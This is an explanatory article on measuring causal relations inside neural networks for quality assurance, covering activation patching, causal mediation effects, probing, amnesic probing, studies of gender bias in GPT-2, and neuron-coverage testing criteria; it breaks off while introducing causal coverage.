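# Measuring causal relations inside neural networks for AI quality assurance

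## What a causal experiment inside a neural network is

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Training on examples sets the numbers that govern those steps, called weights, so nobody can read the network's rules from its code. Quality assurance means gathering evidence that people can rely on a product, both before its release and while they use it. Engineers can inspect ordinary software as well as test it. For neural networks, the evidence has come mostly from testing, in which engineers run the network on a collection of inputs and count the acceptable outputs.

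A test set shows how a network behaves only on the inputs in the set, and users will send others. Suppose a chatbot refuses every harmful request that a tester tries. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, ask whether such a refusal depends on an internal notion of toxicity or on a superficial correlate, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. If every harmful request in the test set mentions such a group, a chatbot relying on either one gets a perfect score. But outside the test set, a chatbot relying on the correlate refuses harmless questions about those groups and answers harmful requests that don't mention them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term underspecification for cases like this, where several different explanations account equally well for the same inputs and outputs.

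In a causal experiment, a tester changes a value inside the network, lets the rest of the computation run, and measures how the output changes. The tester learns how that value affects the output, which a test score does not measure. Like a test score, though, the result may not hold for new inputs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring gap between local success and reliable deployment. For example, removing part of a network may suppress a behaviour on the test prompts but not on prompts of another kind.

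### The parts that an experimenter can change

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from earlier layers, combines them using weights that stay the same for every input, and passes on a new list. An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that part of the network computes while processing one input, so it can change from one input to the next. A neuron is a single position in such a list.

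Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it through two kinds of component. An attention head moves information between positions, so that a name near the start of a sentence can influence the prediction at its end. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time, and its units are called MLP neurons. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model on which researchers have tried many of these methods, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, and 117 million weights in total.

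At the end the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Experimenters usually want a single number for the behaviour under study, and a common choice is the logit difference. Take the text "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The sensible continuation is "Mary", and the score is

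logit(Mary) − logit(John).

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than other scores. It ignores anything that raises both names' logits equally. It also suits transformers because the residual stream is a sum, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference, whereas its effect on a probability depends on the starting probability. Adding 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. However, the logit difference rises when the wrong answer's logit falls as well as when the right answer's logit rises. An intervention that simply damages a model that was favouring "John" can therefore look like an improvement.

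### A causal model with every equation on view

A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each, which computes the variable from its direct causes. Some variables get their values from outside and need no equation. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network in this form:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂).

Here X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two hidden layers, and Y is the output. The functions are the layers. Once the tester has chosen an input and an intervention, nothing random remains, so every run gives the same result.

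An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others alone. The crudest kind sets a neuron in H₂ to zero, regardless of H₁. A less drastic kind replaces the formula for a group of units. In activation patching, the experimenter copies in the value that a part took on another input. Everything before the intervention keeps its value, and the network recomputes everything after it. Causal researchers write do(H₂ = h) for setting H₂ to h, to distinguish this from observing a run in which H₂ happened to equal h.

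Distinguishing causation from correlation takes a great deal of effort in medicine. Patients who take a drug may differ from those who don't, for instance in how ill they are, and that difference can produce a correlation between drug and outcome even if the drug does nothing. A hidden common cause like this is called a confounder. Economists face the same problem when they compare the wages of people with more and less schooling, since family background may affect both schooling and wages. Confounders can also mislead researchers who only observe a neural network. As Joshi and colleagues point out, an activation may predict refusals accurately because an earlier layer drives both the activation and the refusal. But an experimenter can record every variable in the network, so none is hidden, and can set the activation directly, so that earlier layers no longer affect it.

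Medicine also has difficulty measuring how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step, and here the network's advantage is even greater. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gives an example in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001, reposted 2013). A drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. To find out how much of the drug's benefit comes through the aspirin, one would need to know how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken if treated. Nobody can observe this without treating the patient, who would then no longer be untreated. Randomisation does not help, because it compares two different groups. Pearl gets around the problem only by assuming certain statistical independences between what the aspirin intake would have been and how the patient would have responded.

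An experimenter can run the same sentence through a neural network again, with and without an intervention. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) note in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that they therefore avoid the "fundamental problem of causal inference", the impossibility of seeing one individual under two treatments, since they can produce the model's output under any intervention they can think of. Joshi and colleagues are more reserved, holding that claims about what the output would have been under an intervention that nobody ran remain largely unverifiable. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a tester can run any intervention specified as a definite set of numbers. When an intervention is only described in words, such as "had the model taken this request for a harmless one", the tester must first know which numbers match that description,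 and rerunning the network does not reveal them.

Although the network's equations are all available, the experimenter still has to decide, among other things, what to treat as a variable, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. A layer with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible groups of neurons, and Mueller and colleagues add that features which make sense to people often correspond to weighted mixtures of neurons rather than to any group of them. According to *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), interventions on single neurons reveal a causal link to every neuron downstream, which only reproduces the network's wiring diagram. The size of each effect and the inputs on which it occurs are more informative.

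The choice of inputs matters just as much. If the experimenter swaps activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", the experiment can find the components that handle the difference between the two people. It cannot find the components that respond to the topic of political leaders, because both prompts activate those equally. Heimersheim and Nanda, who give this example, stress that such results hold only for the chosen prompts and don't show how the model behaves on others. A tester who wants to apply the results to future users has to argue separately that they generalise.

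### Total, direct and indirect effects

A mediator is an internal part through which an input's influence may pass on its way to the output, as the drug's influence passes through the aspirin. Write X for the input, M for the mediator and Y for the output score. M(x) is the value that M takes by itself when the input is x, and Y(x, m) is the output when the experimenter sets the input to x and the mediator to m. For a change of input from 0 to 1, Pearl defines the following quantities, here for a single case:

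- Total effect: TE = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))
- Natural direct effect: NDE = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

The total effect compares two ordinary runs, one with the original input and one with the changed input. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter changes the input but holds the mediator at its original value. In the drug example, the patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have without it. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter keeps the original input but sets the mediator to the value it would have had under the changed input. The patient then gets no drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take. For a population, the experimenter averages each effect over all the patients or prompts.

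"Natural" means that the mediator takes a value the system itself would have produced. The experimenter could instead set the mediator to any value m and compute Y(1, m) − Y(0, m), the controlled direct effect. There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding other variables constant cannot block the direct path from X to Y.

Now take a network small enough to work out by hand:

M = 2X and Y = M + X + MX.

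Changing X from 0 to 1 moves M from 0 to 2. Four runs cover everything of interest.

| Run | X | M | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run, old input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary run, new input | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| New input, mediator held at its old value | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Old input, mediator set to its new value | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The total effect is 5 − 0 = 5, the direct effect is 1 − 0 = 1, and the indirect effect is 2 − 0 = 2. The direct and indirect effects add up to 3, which leaves 2 units of the total effect unaccounted for.

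They sit in the term MX. This product is zero unless both X and M have moved, and both have moved only in the ordinary run with the new input, where it equals 2. Holding M back in order to measure the direct effect switches the product off. So does holding X back in order to measure the indirect effect. Statisticians have a formula for this leftover, the mediated interaction, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives as

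Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0, M(0)),

and with the numbers from the table it comes to 5 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 2.

The same product makes the indirect effect depend on the direction of the test. The indirect effect of 2 comes from inserting M's new value into the old run. A tester could instead start from the new run, where Y is 5, and undo M's change. Y then falls to 1, a drop of 4, of which 2 is M's own contribution and 2 is the product, which disappears without M's change. In the mediation literature, 2 is the pure natural indirect effect and 4 is the total natural indirect effect, terms also used in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*. One tester could therefore report that M carries 40 percent of the total effect and another that it carries 80 percent, and both would be correct.

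Pearl proved that, in general, the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change has an indirect effect of −4, so the total effect is 1 − (−4) = 5. In a linear model, the total effect is also the sum of the direct and indirect effects. Without the product, the example would be Y = M + X, with a direct effect of 1, an indirect effect of 2 and a total effect of 3. Removing M's change would then lower Y by 2, the same amount that adding it had raised Y. Neural networks are not linear, so testers cannot assume that adding and removing a change will have effects of equal size.

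The interaction can even account for the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and then needs that protein to attack the disease. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works without the other, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, yet the patient recovers. A tester who used only insertion to examine a network part with this structure would conclude that the part is irrelevant.

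The size of such interactions in a trained model has to be measured. GPT-2 small contains a well-studied group of heads that picks out "Mary" in the sentence about the bottle of milk. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested two heads in this group, one of which feeds the other. They changed the earlier head and checked whether the later head's effect on the logit difference stayed the same. In the median run the effect shifted by 2.62 percent of its typical size, and a replication on 24 new prompts met the size criteria they had set beforehand. For this pair, the effect measured in one setting therefore carries over quite well to the other. They regard the result as exploratory because their comparison with control heads remained unresolved, and it does not justify assumptions about other pairs.

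### What was measured, whether it can be known, and how exactly

A sentence such as "this head causes the refusals" does not yet say what anyone measured. The figures of 2 and 4 in the worked example both answer to the description "the effect of M". The remedy is to name the estimand, the exact quantity that the study sets out to measure. Asiaee writes it as an average:

θ = E[score(X, I)], with X drawn from a stated distribution of inputs and I from a stated distribution of interventions.

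Changing any ingredient of the experiment changes the claim it can support. Suppose a tester swaps randomly chosen parts of a network's internal state between two inputs. Giving each part a 10 percent chance of being swapped tests the network under mild disturbances, while a 50 percent chance tests it under severe ones, and a network may do well on one test and badly on the other. The choice of inputs matters too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines the causal model as the network together with its input distribution, so the same weights with a different input distribution are a different object of study. It also describes a common error, which is to measure one quantity and make a claim about another. For example, researchers find that they can read a concept off the activations, then report that the network uses that concept in its computation.

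An experiment may be unable to determine even a well-chosen estimand. An estimand is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind the experiment collects would single out one answer. In the small network, suppose a tester does not know the formula for Y and sees only ordinary runs. M always equals 2X in those runs, so Y = M + X + MX gives the same outputs as Y = 3X + 2X², in which M has no effect on Y. The tester therefore cannot distinguish the two formulas, however many ordinary runs they observe.

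Changing one part at a time helps, but it may not be enough. Suppose the tester changes X and lets M follow, then separately changes M while holding X at 0. The second experiment rules out the formula without M, but neither rules out Y = M + X + 2X². That formula matches the true one on every run of both experiments, yet it gives a direct effect of 3 when the true value is 1. Only a run that sets X and M independently, such as X = 1 with M held at 0, can distinguish the two. Kadu and colleagues calculated how much such experiments leave undetermined when parts depend linearly on one another, as M does on X here. A cubic formula in two variables has ten free coefficients, and changing one part at a time leaves 30 percent of that freedom undetermined. With five variables, the share is 71.4 percent. In the trained models they examined, the dependence was never perfectly linear, so the experiments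 gave some evidence about every difference between cubic formulas, though for some differences it was very weak.

The problem arises even when every equation of a network is available. Those equations contain millions of multiplications and additions, and the tester wants a short account of them, but several short accounts can fit the same experiments.

Published work often passes over this question. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten papers on the inner workings of networks. None had a section on the assumptions its causal claims required, although six discussed some of them in passing. Eight relied at least partly on a score, such as how well an explanation reproduces the model's behaviour, where they should have stated such assumptions. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers by hand, so the counts do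 not estimate how common the practice is. In a further audit, two coders judged thirty papers from their titles and abstracts and again found no dedicated section. This is weaker evidence, since abstracts seldom have room for one.

Measuring an effect in a deterministic network still requires a confidence interval, because the tester almost always wants the average effect over many inputs and can run only a sample of them. For one input, one replacement value and one component, the effect is an exact number, as Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) acknowledge in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. When they computed such exact effects in GPT-2 small, they found that the effect of the same connection varied widely between sentences of the same type.

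## 2018 to 2020: the first causal measurements inside networks

In the late 2010s, researchers who wanted to know what a network used for a prediction relied mostly on saliency maps and probes. A saliency map scores each part of an input, usually each pixel of an image, by its supposed importance to the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one pixel changes slightly. People hoped these maps would help them debug models, find hidden biases and satisfy regulators.

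Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the network. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, which destroys whatever the network has learned, and drew the maps again. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same, so they cannot have shown what the network had learned. Looking at the maps would not have exposed the problem, because they highlight plausible outlines. An edge detector produces very similar pictures without a trained network.

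### Why a property can be readable and yet unused

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property of the input, such as the tense of a sentence, from a network's activations. The network's weights stay fixed. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the method to 2015 studies of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a network. If a probe for tense does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about tense. Many researchers went further and concluded that the network relied on that information.

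A probe can read the tense from a layer even when the network does not use that information. Suppose a layer computes two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the output is 3h₁. A probe may read the tense perfectly from h₂, but changing h₂ will not affect the output.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that a probe can detect information in a trained network that does not help with the network's task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help to separate the answers. A probe on the simplest network trained on this data still identified the tense of new sentences 82.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The figure was 82.4 percent for a network trained on the same number of ordinary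 examples.

Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which other researchers had pretrained on a different task. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings, the probe's accuracy fell to about 61 percent with either kind of training data. They then tried an artificial task, deciding whether two strings begin with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller internal representations retained less of this information. The networks tested were older and smaller designs than transformers, but detecting information with a probe doesn't show that a network uses it, whatever the design.

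Another reason for the gap, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Work cited in *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that probes can recover the correct answer from a language model's activations even when the model gives a wrong one, so a tester who finds the correct answer there cannot assume that the model will give it.

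### Causal effects of concepts and inputs

Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, intervened inside image classifiers. People can rarely interpret single neurons, so the researchers first built larger units. At three or four layers of each classifier, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses activations into a code and reconstructs them from it. They penalised reconstructions that changed the classifier's output and favoured codes with a few smooth patches. Each part of the code mapped where some visual feature occurred in the picture. They treated each map as a concept and interpreted it by looking at pictures with similar maps. One concept seemed to mark a person's outline, and another, feet.

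They then set whole concept maps to zero, each with a probability of 10 percent, and recorded what happened in later layers. To keep the calculation manageable, they averaged each map into a single number and sorted the numbers into two bins. With these data they fitted a Bayesian network, a model that gives the probability of each variable once its direct causes are known. For a concept C and an output Y, the effect of setting C to c is

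P(Y | do(C = c)) − P(Y),

and they averaged this over the values of C, weighted by how probable each value was given the observations. In a pedestrian detector, the strongest concept had an expected effect of 0.175. The outline had 0.097 and the feet had 0.0007, which suggests that the detector made little use of feet.

To get these figures, Harradon and colleagues assumed that each concept depends only on concepts in the previous autoencoded layer, and that a zeroed map still decodes into realistic activations. The averaging also discards a feature's position in the image. They calculated the effects from the fitted Bayesian network and reported no check of its predictions against new interventions in the classifier itself.

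Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, intervened on inputs instead. They wrote the network as a structural causal model and substituted each hidden layer's equation into the next, until only inputs and outputs remained. Their average causal effect of setting input xᵢ to α is

ACE = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline,

where the baseline is the average of the first term over all values that xᵢ can take, each counted as equally likely. Running the network on a whole dataset for every α is slow, so they approximated it by a quadratic around the average input:

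E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(HC).

Here f is the network, μ is the average input with its i-th entry set to α, H is the matrix of second derivatives of f at μ, and C is the covariance matrix of the inputs, with every entry involving xᵢ set to zero.

The calculation assumes that no input causes another, although inputs may share a hidden cause. Under this assumption, setting one input doesn't change the distribution of the others. The assumption fails when a network's prediction becomes its next input, so in those cases Chattopadhyay and colleagues reran the network to see how later inputs changed.

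They tested the method on sequences in which only the first three elements determined the correct label. The method gave the third element an effect of zero, even though the label depended on it. They then replaced each element in turn with random noise in a million test sequences. Noise in the first element changed 1,956 predictions, noise in the second changed 9, and noise in the third changed none. The network had learned not to use the third element, and integrated gradients, a widely used saliency method, had wrongly given it a positive score. But the causal method scored the second element above the first, 0.72 against 0.48, so its scores are a poor guide to how often noise would change a prediction.

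Chattopadhyay and colleagues also criticised integrated gradients for letting the score of one input depend on the others. For y = ab and a starting point of a = b = 2, the method attributes 3.5 to a at the input (3, 5) and 51 at (3, 100), although a is 3 both times. They called this misleading, but raising a from 2 to 3 does add 5 to the output when b is 5 and 100 when b is 100. Their own measure averages over such differences, so it suits questions about typical inputs but can hide a failure on a particular input.

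### Gender bias in GPT-2

Removing the hidden layers from the causal model also removes any chance of finding where in the network an effect arises. Vig and colleagues kept those layers and treated neurons and attention heads as mediators, using Pearl's direct and indirect effects. They studied gender bias in GPT-2, with prompts such as "The nurse said that". Their bias measure was

y = p(he) / p(she),

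with the stereotypical pronoun always in the denominator, so for "doctor" the ratio is the other way up. A value below 1 means that the model favours the stereotype.

For the nurse prompt, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, so the ratio y was about 0.14. When Vig and colleagues changed "nurse" to "man", the probabilities became 31.5 and 2.4 percent, and y rose to 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes in y, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" but gave the neuron the activation it had for "man". They combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts.

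Vig and colleagues studied attention heads using Winobias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun has two possible referents. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the nurse, and "was screaming" fits the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and measured the change in the ratio of the two continuations' probabilities. They treated the attention weights, which determine how much each head draws on each earlier word, as the mediators.

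| GPT-2 version | Weights (millions) | Winobias total effect, selected prompts | Winobias total effect, all prompts | Professions total effect | Professions, sum of single-neuron effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 82 | 0.118 | 0.012 | 130.9 | 6.8 |
| Small | 117 | 0.249 | 0.115 | 112.3 | 4.0 |
| Medium | 345 | 0.774 | 0.474 | 116.0 | 3.5 |
| Large | 774 | 0.751 | 0.427 | 96.9 | 2.1 |
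| Extra large | 1,558 | 1.049 | 0.660 | 225.2 | 2.9 |

A version of GPT-2 small with random weights had total effects of only 0.07 on Winobias and 0.12 on the professions, so training produced the bias. The effect on Winobias mostly grew with model size. The main Winobias results exclude every prompt with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. For GPT-2 small, this filtering left 87 of 160 prompts and more than doubled the average effect.

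The effects were concentrated in a few components. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect on Winobias as changing all of them, and the first six heads chosen were in layers 4 and 5. In one example, one head attended to the stereotypical referent, another to the words just after it, and a third to the other referent. Changing 4 percent of the neurons matched the effect of changing all of them, and more than half of those neurons were in the word embeddings or the first layer. Many of the remaining components reduce the effect, so changing a few strong components can have as large an effect as changing all of them.

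For attention heads, the separate indirect effects added up to nearly the joint effect, with a gap of 0.7 to 11.3 percent. In GPT-2 small, the neurons' separate effects summed to only 4.0, while their joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons reinforce one another, but some of the gap for neurons may come from measuring bias as a ratio. If ten neurons each double the ratio, each has a proportional effect of 1 and their sum is 10, but together they multiply the ratio by 1,024, an effect of 1,023. Measured as logit differences, the ten separate effects would add up to the joint effect. Vig and colleagues report that their findings held under other measures, including differences between probabilities.

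Another problem with the professions test is that its total effect includes ordinary knowledge of English. A model with no bias about nurses would have y = 1 for the nurse prompt. If it still gave y = 13.1 for "man", which is correct grammar, its total effect would be 12.1. The neurons the test finds may therefore represent the meaning of "man" as well as a stereotype about nurses. Winobias avoids this problem because changing the pronoun should not affect the ratio in an unbiased model.

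The pattern for heads also appeared in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predict text from left to right. In BERT, which fills in missing words, the effects looked concentrated or spread out depending on how Vig and colleagues scored the continuations. In the conference version of the study, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, Vig and colleagues warn that a limited set of templates cannot cover all gender bias and that the results may not extend beyond English. They also tried the pronoun "they", but could not separate its singular use from its plural one. They did not test whether altering the ten heads would make the model's writing less biased, or what else it would damage. Later patching studies applied the same kind of swap to factual recall and other behaviours.

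### Removing a property to see whether behaviour changes

Vig and colleagues started from a component and studied what it does, whereas Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, started from a property that a probe could read and removed it. They trained a linear probe on BERT's activations, then deleted the directions the probe relied on by projecting the activations onto the space where its scores are zero. They repeated this, training a new probe on what remained each time, until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they had BERT predict words from the altered activations.

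Any large deletion could harm the model, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows results from the last layer when BERT could see the word it had to predict. Without any deletion, its accuracy was about 94 percent.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy after removing the property (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
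| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could read phrase boundaries easily, but removing them did not hurt BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six properties are too few to rule out a correlation. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT might use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the target word and removed the boundaries at different depths, removal did the most damage in the middle layers. A network can therefore use a property in some layers but not in others.

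The removal deleted only what a linear probe could find, and later layers sometimes made the property readable again. It could also delete too much. To test for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output step. Accuracy recovered fully for broad parts of speech but only to 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so the deletion had also removed other information.

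*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties in the table. With the original method, random deletion this time did more damage than targeted deletion for two of them, grammatical relations and detailed parts of speech. The paper then tested two gentler methods. Mean projection deletes one direction per label, from the average activation for all other labels to the average for that label. LEACE removes all linear information about the property while changing the activations less.

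With both methods, targeted deletion did more harm than random deletion for all three properties, and random deletion did almost no harm. The new results support the claim that BERT uses grammatical information, but the estimated effect is much smaller. Removing grammatical relations lowered word accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points, compared with 87 in the original study.

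## 2018 to 2025: causal relations between neurons in software testing and repair

Software engineers who began testing neural networks had to decide how much testing was enough. For ordinary programs, they often measure coverage, the share of a program that the tests exercise. Statement coverage counts lines of code. If the tests run 80 of a program's 100 lines, coverage is 80 percent, and the tests cannot have revealed a fault in the other 20. Full coverage does not guarantee quality, because a test can run a faulty line with an input that happens to produce the right answer. Even for ordinary software, much of the evidence about coverage is correlational. According to *Causal Inference for the Effect of Code Coverage on Bug Introduction* (2026), researchers had compared coverage with the bugs that developers introduce but had not estimated its causal effect on them.

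Statement coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because almost all of the code runs on every input. DeepXplore, a 2017 paper on a testing tool of the same name, proposed neuron coverage instead. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5, in at least one test. In a network of ten neurons, if one test puts neurons 1 to 4 above the threshold and another puts neurons 3 to 7 above it, coverage is 70 percent.

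*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many refinements that followed. One divides each neuron's range of activations in training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another, surprise coverage, measures how far the activations on each test input are from those on the training data, sorts these distances into bins, and counts the bins that contain at least one.

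Neuron coverage is only loosely analogous to code coverage. Programmers write each line of code for a purpose, so a line that no test has run points to a case nobody has checked. An inactive neuron does not indicate a missing test in this way, and a tester can raise neuron coverage without adding tests by lowering the activation threshold. Researchers therefore have to measure whether higher coverage helps to find faults.

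### Whether higher neuron coverage makes better tests

Early studies reported that test suites with high coverage exposed many errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributed many of these errors to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network get them wrong. Such inputs exist almost everywhere in the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural inputs are sparse there. The testing tools searched for adversarial examples while raising coverage, so the search alone, rather than the higher coverage, could account for the errors. On natural inputs, the same researchers found no significant correlation between these kinds of coverage and the misclassification rate, according to Guo and colleagues.

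Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, varied neuron coverage directly by adding a reward for higher coverage to existing algorithms for making adversarial examples. They judged the resulting test suites by the defects detected, how natural the inputs looked, and how evenly the network's predictions were spread across the classes. The spread matters because if the network classifies nearly every image in a suite of digits as "8", the suite reveals little about how it handles other digits. Pushing for higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and more lopsided predictions.

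*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage scores with the number of faults that subsets of tests revealed. No score had a statistically significant correlation with the number of faults across all the models, datasets and subset sizes. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that coverage was also only weakly related to robustness, the ability to keep giving the right answer when an input changes slightly.

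Some later re-examinations were partly favourable. In a 2024 study that Guo and colleagues review, researchers compared test suites of equal size so that larger suites had no advantage. Surprise coverage rose with the share of adversarial examples in a suite, but coverage based on neuron outputs did not. Neuron coverage rose with the number of classes among the inputs, mainly when that number was small. It can therefore serve as a rough measure of variety, although a tester with labelled inputs can simply count the classes.

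Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics*, avoided the need for labels by altering inputs in ways that should have a known effect on the output and counting how often the network violated that expectation. According to Guo and colleagues, some coverage scores correlated with the violation rate, but the correlations changed with the size of the test set, the kind of alteration and the dataset.

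Part of the disagreement comes from uncertainty about what a good coverage score should do. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that a suite of only unusual cases may find many faults while covering little of the network's normal behaviour. An experiment that credits a criterion for scoring adversarial suites above ordinary ones therefore assumes, without showing, that adversarial suites should score higher.

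Kim and colleagues mainly criticize a criterion from *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) that uses no thresholds and scores a test suite by how much the activations in each layer vary, separately and together. Suppose two tests give one neuron the activations 10 and −10. The variance is 100. If the tester adds tests with activations 5 and −5, the variance falls to 62.5, although the larger suite has exercised the neuron more. The 2021 paper proposes counting only the tests that raise the score, but then the same four tests score 100 if the first pair runs first and 62.5 if the second pair does. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that reordering the tests could lower the score by as much as 10.42 percent.

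### Requiring tests to show that one neuron affects another

Counting active neurons doesn't measure how they influence one another. Aviation applies a stricter rule, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), to its most safety-critical software. For example, a cockpit warning should sound if the landing gear is up and either the altitude is low or the flaps are extended. The warning is the decision, and the three facts it depends on are the conditions. For each condition, the tests must include two cases that differ only in that condition and lead to different decisions.

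| Test | Gear up | Altitude low | Flaps extended | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 show the effect of the gear, tests 1 and 3 show the effect of the altitude, and tests 3 and 4 show the effect of the flaps.

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) carried this rule over to networks. Each neuron becomes a decision, and the neurons in the layer before it are its conditions. In many networks a neuron passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so the sign of the sum plays the part of true or false. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ cover the pair formed by neuron i in one layer and neuron j in the next if:

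- neuron i has a different sign on x₁ and x₂,
- every other neuron in i's layer has the same sign on both, and
- neuron j has a different sign on x₁ and x₂.

Sign-sign coverage requires a sign change in both features of a pair from adjacent layers, where a feature is a single neuron or a group of neurons. Three variants replace one or both sign changes with a change in value that is large enough according to a chosen function. Since every neuron forms a pair with every neuron in the next layer, two adjacent layers of 1,000 neurons each contain a million pairs.

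The criterion's purpose, in the words of *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, is to give evidence that a condition "independently affects" the decision. But the other neurons need to keep only their signs, and their values can change a great deal. Suppose that neurons A and B feed C, and that

C = max(A, 0) + max(B, 0) − 1.

On one input, A is −0.1 and B is 0.5, which makes C −0.5. On another, A is 0.1 and B is 2, which makes C 1.1. A and C change sign between the two inputs and B does not, so the inputs cover the pair (A, C). But if the tester reruns the second input with A set back to −0.1, C is still positive, at 1.0. Only the change in B was enough to turn C positive. MC/DC avoids this problem in ordinary code because a true-or-false condition that keeps its value has not changed.

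Finding suitable pairs of inputs is difficult. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) combines ordinary runs with symbolic analysis, which represents the network's computation as a set of constraints. As long as no neuron changes sign, a network of this kind is linear, so a standard solver can look for a new input that meets the remaining requirements. The solver is too slow for large networks, and according to Guo and colleagues, the work that introduced the MC/DC criteria handled those with a quicker search that starts from adversarial changes to an input. When such a search exposes errors, its success may be due to the adversarial starting point, which was also a problem with the early neuron coverage results.

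### Inferring causal links from recorded activations

In *CC*, Ji, Ma and Yuan (2023) introduced a criterion they call causal coverage. They argued that existing criteria could not represent how one neuron influences later ones, or how neurons jointly produce a prediction. CC represents the network as a graph in which an arrow from one neuron to another stands for a causal relation, and it infers the arrows from the network's activations on a set of inputs.

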